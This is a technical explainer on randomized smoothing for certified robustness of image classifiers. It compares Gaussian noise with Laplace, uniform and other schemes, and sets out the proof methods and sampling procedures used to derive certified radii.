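# Smoothing schemes for certified robustness beyond Gaussian noise, and how they compare with it

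## How does Gaussian smoothing certify a classifier, and how are smoothing schemes compared?

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same when someone alters the input by a limited amount. The ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, is usually a neural network that sorts images into classes. Randomized smoothing runs it many times, each time on a copy of the image with fresh random noise, and returns the most common class. The larger the majority, the further an attacker has to move the image to overturn it, and a theorem gives that distance. The standard scheme uses Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, with the same strength in every pixel. Researchers have since tried noise of other shapes, noise that differs from pixel to pixel, and schemes that hide parts of the image instead of adding noise. They usually compare these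 schemes with the Gaussian one.

### Adversarial changes and their size

Neural networks misclassify some inputs that look harmless to people, called adversarial examples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives two well-known cases. In one, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an attacker adds imperceptible noise. In the other, a stop sign has stickers on it, and people still recognize it but networks may not. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f at the input x if x′ lies within a small distance ε of x and f(x′) differs from f(x).

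Empirical defences try to make such examples hard to find. The most successful, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. But a failed attack does little to prove that a model is robust, and stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack, known or unknown, can succeed within a stated limit. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks as overestimating a model's robustness and certificates as underestimating it. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, so it does not scale. In the survey, only smoothing gave certificates for networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

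The "stated limit" is the threat model, the set of changes that an attacker may make. Four measures of a change's size are common. The ℓ0 size is the number of features (for an image, pixel values) that the change alters. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest single change. These measures rank changes very differently. The three changes below have nearly the same ℓ2 size, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

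| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 value by 255/255 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 values by 25/255 | 100 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 values by 8/255 | 1,000 | 31.4 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

A sticker on a road sign is an attack of small ℓ0 size because it changes only a few pixels, though it can change them by any amount. A change of lighting changes every pixel slightly, so the ℓ∞ size describes it better.

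### The guarantee

Write f for the base classifier, x for the input and ε for a random vector whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give on x + ε. Call the probability of that winning class ρ, the top-class probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if ρ exceeds ½, then g gives the same answer at x + δ for every change δ with an ℓ2 size below

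R = σΦ⁻¹(ρ).

Here R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(ρ) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share ρ of the draws falls. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. With the same noise, a narrow majority of ρ = 0.6 gives a radius of only 0.13, while ρ = 0.99 gives 1.16.

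The formula can be explained geometrically. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on x, and an attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If the cloud is wide compared with δ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so most of the votes cannot change. Cohen and colleagues say that large random changes "drown out" small adversarial ones. The maximum number of votes that can change depends on where the base classifier draws its boundaries. The theorem assumes nothing about them, so it must cover the worst case. Cohen and colleagues show, with an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that the worst boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. If this boundary leaves a share ρ of the cloud on the winning side, it is exactly σΦ⁻¹(ρ) from x. As long as the attacker moves x by less than that distance, the centre of the cloud stays on the winning side, so the winning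 class keeps more than half the votes.

The radius R is tight, meaning that no larger ℓ2 radius can be proved for Gaussian noise from ρ alone. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same ρ whose smoothed answer changes. A given network may still be robust to larger changes. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which g returns one class everywhere, so its true radius is infinite, but the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. The certificate applies to g, not f, and guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that it is correct.

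Their theorem has a slightly more general form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. Setting p₂ to 1 − p₁ gives the short formula, which most implementations use, as Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. Cohen's group justified it by observing that the votes the winner misses usually go to a single rival. When those votes are split among several rivals, the short formula gives a smaller radius than the general one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the general formula never gives a smaller radius and can give a positive one even when p₁ is below ½. For example, with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.1, the general formula certifies a radius of about 0.26, while the short formula certifies nothing.

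Voting over noisy copies predates this theorem and began as a heuristic without proof. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a way of randomizing a computation on a database so that changing one record hardly shifts the distribution of the output. They treated the pixels of an image as the records, added Laplace or Gaussian noise to the input or to an early layer of the network, and interpreted the privacy bound as a robustness bound. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and gave a separate guarantee against ℓ1 changes with Laplace noise. Both Gaussian bounds are valid but loose. For σ = 0.5, a winner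 at 0.9 and a runner-up at 0.1, the Lecuyer group's formula gives a radius of about 0.20 and the Li group's about 0.52, while the tight theorem gives 0.64. The smoothed classifier is the same in all three cases, and the radius grows only because the proof improves. A smoothing scheme here therefore means the rule for making the noisy copies together with its proof.

### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute ρ exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used the following procedure and settings.

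1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on ρ that fails with probability at most α = 0.001. They used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for counts of this kind.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

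The second step uses fresh copies because choosing the class and estimating its probability from the same votes would bias the estimate in favour of a class that received extra votes by chance. A wrong choice in the first step does not weaken the guarantee, because the chosen class will then normally fail to reach a majority in the second step and the procedure will abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound on ρ is then about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, just below the ideal 0.64. With 900 of 1,000 votes, the bound drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

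Sampling lowers the certified radius far more when ρ is near 1. If all 100,000 votes agree, the true ρ may be 1 and the true radius infinite, but n unanimous votes support a lower bound on ρ of only α^(1/n), here 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, no input can receive a certified radius above 3.8σ. More samples raise this limit very slowly. Certifying 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and certifying 5σ takes about 24 million.

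Certification is slow. On 2019 hardware, Cohen's group needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture and 15 seconds for one from CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes). Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, but the routine abstained on 12% of the pictures. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the answer of g, but can push the vote so close to even that the prediction routine abstains. Sampling remains the method's main practical burden. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still puts the usual number of copies in the tens or hundreds of thousands per input. *RRISE* (2026) trains a surrogate model that infers the radius in a single pass, with certified accuracy close to that of full sampling.

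### Noise level, certified accuracy and fair comparison

Each certified radius applies to a single input. To judge a whole classifier, researchers report its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is the plain accuracy of the smoothed classifier, and it cannot rise as r grows. The table below gives Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, in percent, for four noise levels. For each row, they trained the base classifier on images with that level of noise.

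| Radius r | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| σ = 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Best σ at each r | 83 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling of 3.8σ, which is 0.46 for the first row, 0.95 for the second and 1.9 for the third. The rest of the table shows the trade-off that σ controls. The formula multiplies by σ, so more noise means a larger radius for the same ρ. But more noise also destroys the content of the image, so the base classifier errs more often and ρ falls. Li and colleagues had already noted that the best σ is not obvious for this reason. Past a certain point, the fall in ρ outweighs the increase in σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses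 classes that occupy a bounded or narrow region of the input space. As σ grows, more of the noise cloud falls outside the region, and the certified radius first rises, then shrinks and finally vanishes. In the paper's experiments, the average radius peaked at a σ between 0.5 and 1.

The last row takes the best σ at each radius, and comparisons often use this curve. On ImageNet in 2019, its certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. (The summary table at the front of the paper lists the 19% under σ = 0.50, which must be a mistake, since 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius of 2.0 at that noise level. The appendix lists it under σ = 1.00.) Better training and denoisers have since raised such numbers, still with Gaussian noise.

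No single classifier attains this curve. The model with 83% plain accuracy on CIFAR-10 certifies nothing at radius 0.5, and the best model at radius 1.5 misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, call this trade-off a fundamental limitation of a global σ and found that the σ giving the largest radius varies considerably between CIFAR-10 images. The curve also favours schemes with more settings to tune, since each setting adds another candidate at every radius.

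Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue convincingly against condensing the curve into the average certified radius over the test set. They prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and because its votes are unanimous, its certified radius on every cat is the maximal 3.8σ, however large σ is. The average is also misleading in less extreme cases. Because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, small gains on easy images outweigh losses on hard ones, and how much the easy images count depends on the sampling budget. Sun, Mao and colleagues also reached a record average on CIFAR-10 using methods that included discarding the hard training images. They propose reporting the distribution of ρ over the test set instead.

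Even certified accuracy at a fixed radius is comparable only on the same data at the same resolution. For example, a classifier for small images can classify larger ones after averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise, so noise of 2σ on the large image gives the same vote distribution as noise of σ on the small one, and the certified ℓ2 radius doubles.

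Comparing schemes across threat models requires converting their radii. The ℓ2 size of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 size, so a Gaussian radius R also holds against ℓ1 changes of size up to R. For ℓ∞ changes, the radius is R divided by the square root of the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so the radius of 0.64 from the example above shrinks to about 0.012, or 3 steps on the usual scale of 255. For ℓ0 changes, R covers fewer than R² arbitrary alterations, so a radius of 0.64 does not cover a change to even one pixel value. Gaussian smoothing thus gives some guarantee against most kinds of change, though often a weak one, and a scheme built for another threat model is useful only if it beats the converted radius.

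### Ways to depart from the standard scheme

The simplest change to Gaussian smoothing is to draw the additive noise, a random vector independent of the input, from a different distribution. Laplace and uniform noise are the usual choices against ℓ1 changes, and Yang and colleagues derived certified radii for many distributions. Another option is to keep the same noise and measure more than ρ. Li, Xie and Li classify smoothing certificates by the information they use. Zeroth-order certificates use only the vote shares, while first-order certificates also use the rate at which the shares change as the input moves.

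Other schemes randomize the input without adding noise to it. Splitting cuts the range of pixel values at random points and gives the base classifier only the piece that each value falls into. If the set of possible cuts is small and finite, one can try them all and count the votes exactly. This is called derandomization, and it removes the failure probability α. Ablation hides part of the input and marks it as missing, which suits defense against attackers who can change a few features or one patch by any amount. For features that take only a few values, such as black and white pixels, a scheme can flip the values at random for the same purpose.

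Other schemes vary the strength of the noise or apply it to something other than pixels. Some give each feature its own amount of noise, an approach that *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) continues. Some choose σ separately for each input. The attacker's change might then alter the choice of σ as well, so Sun, Mao and Vechev certify that choice with a second smoothed model. Others add noise to the parameter of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of a blur, so the certified radius is in degrees or units of blur instead of pixel values.

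## How is a guarantee derived when the noise is not Gaussian?

The Gaussian proof finds the worst base classifier with the measured top-class probability ρ and works out how far an attacker has to move the input to change the prediction. Neither step requires Gaussian noise, but the calculation is much harder with most other noise, and researchers have found several ways to do it.

### The worst base classifier

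Call the part of the input space where the base classifier does not return the winning class its losing region. A noisy copy of x falls into it with probability 1 − ρ, which may rise when an attacker shifts the noise cloud by a change v. Yang and colleagues define a growth function G(p, v) as the largest probability that any region can have after the shift if it had probability p before. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer under every allowed change v as long as

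G(1 − ρ, v) < ½.

There are infinitely many regions, but a greedy rule finds the worst one. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) presents the task as a fractional knapsack problem. The most valuable way to fill a bag of limited capacity, when any fraction of an item can be taken, is to start with the items that have the most value per kilogram. Here the items are the points of the input space. The weight of a point is its probability density before the shift, its value is its density after the shift, and the capacity is 1 − ρ. If q is the density of the noise and positions are relative to the original input, the worst region is built by adding points in decreasing order of the ratio q(x − v)/q(x) until its probability before the shift reaches 1 − ρ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proved in 1933 for statistical tests, where the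 task is also to find a region that is improbable under one distribution and as probable as possible under another.

A small example has only four possible noisy copies.

| Noisy copy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the shift | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Probability after the shift | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

If ρ is 0.8, the losing region has probability 0.2. The worst choice is all of A and half of B, which has probability 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 after the shift. That is less than ½, so the answer cannot change. If ρ is 0.75, the worst choice is all of A and three quarters of B, which has probability 0.525 after the shift, so there is no guarantee.

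For Gaussian noise the ratio is exp((x·v − ‖v‖²/2)/σ²), where v is the change, ‖v‖ is its ℓ2 size, and x·v is the inner product. The ratio depends only on x's position along v, so the points where it exceeds a given cutoff form a half-space. This explains the flat boundary in the Gaussian proof. The noise along v is a one-dimensional Gaussian, so after a change of ℓ2 size r the winner has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − r/σ). This bound equals ½ at r = σΦ⁻¹(ρ), which is the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

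The calculation is rarely this simple for other noise. For Laplace noise of scale b, the likelihood ratio is exp((‖x‖₁ − ‖x − v‖₁)/b), where ‖x‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. If v changes several features, the points where the ratio exceeds a cutoff form a region with many corners, whose probability is hard to compute directly.

### The level set method

Yang and colleagues proposed two ways around this difficulty. One, the level set method, is exact but needs a highly symmetric density. A level set is a surface on which the density is constant. If the noise density depends only on the distance from the centre and decreases with it, the level sets are concentric spheres.

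Before the shift, all points on a given sphere have the same density. After the shift, the points nearest the new centre have the highest density. The worst region therefore cuts a cap out of each sphere, and a standard formula gives the share of the sphere that the cap covers. Adding up the caps over all spheres reduces an integral over thousands of dimensions to a one-dimensional integral. The method then builds a table of radii as follows.

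1. Choose a list of radii.
2. For each radius r, search for the cutoff on the ratio at which the worst region has probability exactly ½ after a shift of size r.
3. Compute the probability p of that region before the shift, and store it with r.

Certifying an image means looking up the largest r in the table whose p is at least 1 − ρ. The table depends only on the noise and the number of features, so one table is enough for all images and networks.

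The calculation assumes one direction for the shift. With spherical noise and ℓ2 changes, all directions are equivalent, so the radius is exact. In other cases, a single direction gives only an upper limit on the true radius, because an attacker may do better with another direction. Yang and colleagues can carry out the calculation efficiently only for spheres, cubes and similarly symmetric level sets.

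### The differential method

The differential method applies to many more distributions and often gives a formula instead of a table. It considers how fast the losing probability can grow when the attacker starts to move the input. Let Φ(p) be the highest rate, per unit of the attacker's change, at which any region of probability p can gain probability under a tiny shift. (Yang and colleagues chose this symbol for their growth bound. It is not the Gaussian function Φ.) The certified radius is then at least

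R = ∫ dp/Φ(p), with p running from 1 − ρ to ½.

The proof moves the input along a straight line from x to x + δ. At each point, the losing probability can grow no faster than Φ allows for its current value. To raise that probability from 1 − ρ to ½, the size of the change must therefore be at least the sum, over small increases in probability, of each increase divided by the maximum growth rate at that value. The shortest travel time on a road with varying speed limits is calculated the same way, by dividing the length of each stretch by its speed limit and adding the results.

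Computing Φ(p) takes another greedy argument. Write the density as e^(−ψ). If the input moves in direction u, a region gains probability at a rate equal to the integral over the region of the slope of ψ in direction u, weighted by the density. The fastest-growing region therefore consists of the points where this slope is largest, up to a total probability of p. The rate is also linear in u, so the proof needs to check only the corners of the set of changes of size 1. For ℓ1 changes, each corner is a change to a single feature, so the proof can ignore changes spread over several features.

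One example is noise with a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖∞/λ), where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. It has cubes as level sets, and its features are not independent. If there are d features, the first one is the largest in absolute value, and positive, with probability 1/(2d). In that part of the space the slope along the first feature is 1/λ. It is −1/λ in the mirror image and zero everywhere else. So for p between 1/(2d) and ½, the growth bound has the constant value 1/(2dλ), and the integral gives R = 2dλ(ρ − ½). (For ρ above 1 − 1/(2d), the formula has an extra logarithmic term.)

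The method may give a smaller radius than necessary, because the integral allows the worst region to change at every point along the attacker's path, whereas a real base classifier has one fixed losing region. Yang and colleagues measured this shortfall for a spherical distribution to which both methods apply. With 2 or 4 features the differential radius was very slightly too small, and with 32 or 1,024 features the two curves were indistinguishable. Images have thousands of features, so the shortfall hardly matters for them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still refers to Yang and colleagues' recipe for computing the bounds of non-Gaussian schemes.

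### Three formulas for ℓ1 changes

The most useful result of the differential method covers ℓ1 changes and noise drawn independently for each feature from the same symmetric, log-concave density. A density is log-concave if it has the form e^(−φ) with a convex φ, so its logarithm falls at a constant or increasing rate away from the centre. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise all qualify.

The derivation is short. Only a change to one feature matters, as explained above, and the slope in that direction is the derivative of φ at the noise value of that feature. Because φ is convex, this slope never falls as the noise value rises. The fastest-growing region of probability p therefore consists of all points where the noise in this feature exceeds some value c, chosen so that the noise exceeds c with probability p. Integrating the slope over that region gives Φ(p) = h(c), where h is the density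 of the noise in one feature. When c rises by dc, p falls by h(c)dc, so each step dp/Φ(p) in the integral has length exactly dc. At p = ½ the value of c is 0, because the noise is symmetric. The whole integral is then the value of c at p = 1 − ρ, and

R = CDF⁻¹(ρ).

Here CDF is the cumulative distribution function of the noise in a single feature, so the ℓ1 radius is the value that this noise stays below with probability ρ. The radius is tight because a base classifier that thresholds one feature has the same losing region all along the attacker's path, and the probability of that region grows at the maximal rate throughout.

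For the three common kinds of noise, the formula gives

- Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ: R = σΦ⁻¹(ρ), with the Gaussian Φ again;
- Laplace noise of scale b: R = −b·ln(2(1 − ρ));
- uniform noise on [−λ, λ]: R = λ(2ρ − 1).

The Gaussian radius is the converted ℓ2 radius, so one cannot prove a larger radius against ℓ1 changes from ρ alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other groups had already proved the Laplace and uniform formulas separately. The theorem covers the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform cases together.

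A comparison should use noise with the same standard deviation in each case. For a standard deviation of 0.5, b is about 0.354 and λ is about 0.866. The table gives the resulting ℓ1 radii. In the last column, ρ is the highest lower bound obtainable from 100,000 unanimous votes.

| ρ | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.9 |
| Laplace | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.38 | 3.1 |
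| Uniform | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a ρ of about 0.93, but its radius can never exceed λ. Laplace noise gives the smallest radius for narrow majorities and by far the largest for near-unanimous votes. These comparisons assume the same ρ for each kind of noise, but a network may well reach a higher ρ under one kind than another, which would change the comparison.

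If φ is instead concave on each side of the centre, the density has a sharp peak and heavy tails, as with the symmetric Pareto distribution. φ is then steepest next to the centre, so the fastest-growing region is a slab that starts at the centre of the cloud. The differential method still gives a radius, as an integral, but this radius is smaller than necessary because the slab moves with the cloud, so no fixed base classifier loses votes at the maximal rate throughout the shift.

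### The dual formulation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, arrived at the same worst case by optimization. They consider all functions on the input space with values between 0 and 1, and look for the one with the lowest winning probability after the shift, under the constraint that it had probability ρ before. A Lagrange multiplier μ puts a price on the constraint. Exchanging the order of minimum and maximum then yields a lower bound on the winner's probability after the change, which is the largest value over μ ≥ 0 of

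μρ − max over v of ∫ max(0, μq(z) − q(z − v)) dz.

In the four-copy example with ρ = 0.8, the best multiplier is μ = 1.5. The first term is then 1.2 and the integral, here a sum, is 0.65, so the bound is 0.55. This agrees with the greedy rule, which gives a losing probability of 0.45. With μ = 1, the integral is the total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0.3 in the example, so the bound drops to 0.50, which is just too low for a guarantee.

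Every μ gives a valid bound, so a poor search for the best μ weakens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it. Zhang and colleagues interpret the two terms as accuracy and robustness, which led them to design noise that stays closer to the original image.

The maximum over v is harder to find. For the noise it studies, the paper uses a symmetry argument to find the worst change v. The bound is exact if the same v is worst for every μ, which the paper states is true in all its cases. The formulation reproduces the Gaussian and Laplace radii. A new kind of noise without such symmetry would first require another way to find the worst v.

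### Certificates from divergences

The methods above use the full likelihood ratio between the original and the shifted noise. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) replaces this ratio with one or a few numbers, called f-divergences. An f-divergence measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging f(ratio) over the original distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses f(t) = t·ln t.

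The first step is to compute the largest divergence ε that any allowed change can cause, and the second is to find the worst outcome among all distributions within ε of the original. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) restates the second step as a small convex problem whose three unknowns are the new probabilities of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes combined. The divergence between the new and the measured probabilities must not exceed ε. If the winner's lead over the runner-up cannot become negative under this constraint, the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

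Bounding the divergence is convenient, but it gives a smaller radius than the exact calculation. With Gaussian noise, an ℓ2 change of size r causes a Kullback–Leibler divergence of r²/(2σ²), and the radius is σ√(−ln(4ρ(1 − ρ))). For σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 that is 0.51, compared with the exact 0.64. With Laplace noise and ℓ1 changes, the same ρ gives about 1.21b instead of 1.61b. The radius is smaller because the guarantee must also hold for many distributions within ε of the original that are not shifted copies of the noise, and that no attacker could produce.

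Using all the hockey-stick divergences together avoids the loss. These have f(t) = max(0, t − κ), one for each cutoff κ, and Dvijotham's group showed that the resulting certificate is tight. This agrees with the dual formulation, whose integral is a hockey-stick divergence up to a constant. But these divergences are hard to compute, and the group used them only for Gaussian noise.

Yang and colleagues criticize the framework because, although it covers arbitrary noise in principle, someone has to work out ε by hand for each pair of noise and threat model. They say Dvijotham's group could do this for densities of the form exp(−‖x‖ₚ) only against changes measured in the same ℓp norm. By contrast, the differential method can, for example, give certificates for Laplace noise against ℓ∞ changes. With Laplace noise and identical training, the exact formula also gave higher certified accuracy than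 the divergence certificates. Yang and colleagues are comparing a rival method with their own, but *Position* (2025) likewise finds that worst-case analysis has performed better than certificates from differential privacy or the Rényi divergence. Dvijotham's group also has a "full-information" variant that uses more statistics of the base classifier and can certify larger radii, but Yang and colleagues say it is 100 times slower than methods that use only ρ.

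Divergences are most useful when the randomization has several stages, because one can bound each stage separately and combine the results. Rose and Oprea consider attackers who corrupt part of the training data as well as the test input. Their defence draws a random subsample of the training set, adds noise to features and labels, and trains a model on the result. If it draws k examples from n with replacement, there are nᵏ possible subsamples, and the likelihood ratio of the whole mixture is intractable. The divergence can still be bounded by pairing the original and corrupted versions of each subsample, grouping the pairs that share a bound, and averaging the bounds. Rose and Oprea describe the resulting certificates as the first against ℓp-bounded poisoning for subsampling combined with Laplace, Gaussian or uniform noise. *CRFL* (2021) applies the same idea to noise on the parameters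 of a jointly trained model and derives a closed formula from the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Numerical search

*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) searches for the certified radius with a program that accepts any continuous noise density and any ℓp norm, so it doesn't need a separate derivation for each kind of noise.

1. Pick a candidate change δ, draw noise samples, and estimate from them how the likelihood ratio is distributed.
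2. Use the Neyman–Pearson rule to compute the worst-case probabilities of the winner and the runner-up after the change.
3. Scale δ up or down by binary search until the two are equal.
4. Repeat with other directions and keep the smallest change found. The program uses particle swarm optimization, in which a set of candidates moves step by step towards the best ones so far.

The program took under 10 seconds per image to derive a radius, whereas a formula or a table takes almost no time. But it handles mixtures of distributions for which no formula is known, and its results closely match exact radii where those exist. It can also show that a proof is loose. For Pareto noise, the radius of Hong and colleagues is larger than that of Yang and colleagues, as expected from the moving slab, although the comparison table of Hong and colleagues lists the methods of Yang and colleagues as "strictly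 tight".

The search over directions is the weak point. The certified radius is the size of the smallest change that could overturn the vote, and a search can only overestimate a minimum. If the swarm misses the worst direction, the reported radius is too large, and an attack inside it may succeed. An imprecise Zhang-style multiplier or a loose divergence makes the radius too small, which is safe. Hong and colleagues start the swarm from symmetric positions, analyse its convergence, and report that no attack they tried succeeded within the radii. They call the result approximately tight, but for noise without a known worst direction, it is an unproven estimate of the certified radius.

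## Why does uniform noise do better than Gaussian noise against ℓ1 changes?

In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, uniform noise certified far more images against ℓ1 changes than Gaussian or Laplace noise did. This is partly because, after a small shift, a cube overlaps its old position more than a ball of the same volume does. The larger reason seems to be that image networks stay much more accurate under uniform noise.

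### The uncovered part

Suppose the noise is uniform on a set S of volume 1, so that the noisy copies of x fill a copy of S centred on x. An attacker who moves x by v moves this set by v as well. Where the old and new sets overlap, the density is the same before and after, so nothing changes there. The danger lies in the part of the new set that the old one does not cover. No noisy copy of x could land in it, so the base classifier can be wrong everywhere in that part without any effect on ρ. In the worst case, the losing probability therefore rises by exactly the uncovered volume, and the answer cannot change as long as

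(1 − ρ) + Vol((S + v) \ S) < ½.

Here (S + v) \ S is the uncovered part. If S is convex and the shift is short, the uncovered volume is the length of the shift times the size of the shadow that S casts in that direction. For example, suppose a two-dimensional shape of area 1 shifts by a small distance r along one axis. A square with sides parallel to the axes has a shadow of width 1, so the uncovered area is r. The uncovered area is 1.13r for a disc and 1.41r for a diamond (a square standing on its corner). These differences grow with the number of features. Yang and colleagues calculated that in high dimensions the factor is still 1 for the cube but approaches √e, about 1.65, for the ball and e, about 2.72, for the diamond.

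The diamond is the worst of the three noise shapes against ℓ1 changes, even though it has the same shape as the threat model, the set of changes of ℓ1 size up to 1.

If a cube with sides of length 2λ is shifted by v, and no feature moves by more than 2λ, the share of the original cube left uncovered is 1 − ∏(1 − |vᵢ|/(2λ)). This share is at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ). Setting this bound equal to ρ − ½ gives the radius λ(2ρ − 1), which is the differential method's formula for uniform noise.

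The limit is exact only when the attacker changes a single feature, but a single pixel value can change by at most 1 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. An adversarial image has to stay within that range, since anyone could detect one that didn't. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (2023) uses this fact to derive larger ℓ1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise. Such a gain can arise with the cube, for example, because a change of ℓ1 size 4 has to alter at least four pixel values. With λ = 6.06 (a standard deviation of 3.5), the uncovered share is then at most 0.29 instead of 0.33, and a ρ of 0.79 is enough for a certificate instead of 0.83.

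### Wulff crystals

Yang and colleagues looked for the set of a given volume that has the smallest uncovered part under the worst small shift, and recognized this as a problem from physics. A crystal's surface energy depends on which way its faces point, and in 1901 the Russian physicist George Wulff described the shape that minimizes the total of this energy for a fixed volume. A soap bubble, the simplest case, is round because its surface energy is the same in every direction.

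The proof that the Wulff crystal is the best set takes four steps.

1. The worst allowed shift uncovers at least as much as the average over the corners of the threat model.
2. For small shifts, this average is a sum over the surface of S in which each piece of surface counts according to its direction. It has the form of a surface energy.
3. The Wulff crystal has the lowest such energy for its volume.
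4. The crystal looks the same from every corner of the threat model, so its worst shift uncovers no more than the average one. No other set can do better.

The corners of the ℓ1 threat model are changes to one feature, up or down. Faces perpendicular to an axis then have the lowest surface energy, so the crystal is a cube. For ℓ2 changes, every direction counts as a corner and all faces have the same surface energy, so the crystal is a ball. The cube would be a poor choice against ℓ2 changes, because a short shift along its diagonal uncovers √d times as much volume as an equally long shift along an axis, where d is the number of features. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

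A theorem of Yang and colleagues extends the result to noise that is not uniform. It compares any symmetric density with all other symmetric densities whose regions above each density cutoff have the same volumes. Among these densities, Φ(½), the growth bound of the differential method at p = ½, is lowest when the regions are scaled copies of the Wulff crystal.

The theorem covers only images that the smoothed classifier barely gets right, not those with a large majority, which receive large radii. This is because the integral for the certified radius starts at 1 − ρ, so Φ(½) alone determines the radius only if ρ is just above ½. The theorem also determines the shape of the level sets, but not how the density falls from one to the next. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, cite the theorem to justify uniform noise, but note that strictly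 it favours every density with cubic level sets.

### Comparison at equal standard deviation

The theorem compares densities by volume, while experiments usually compare them by standard deviation. For independent features, Φ(½) is the density of the noise at its centre. At a standard deviation of 1, this density is 0.289 for uniform, 0.399 for Gaussian and 0.707 for Laplace noise, and no density with that standard deviation has a maximum below 0.289. Uniform noise is therefore also the best choice near ρ = ½ when standard deviations are equal. Its radius there is 1.38 times the Gaussian radius and 2.45 times the Laplace radius.

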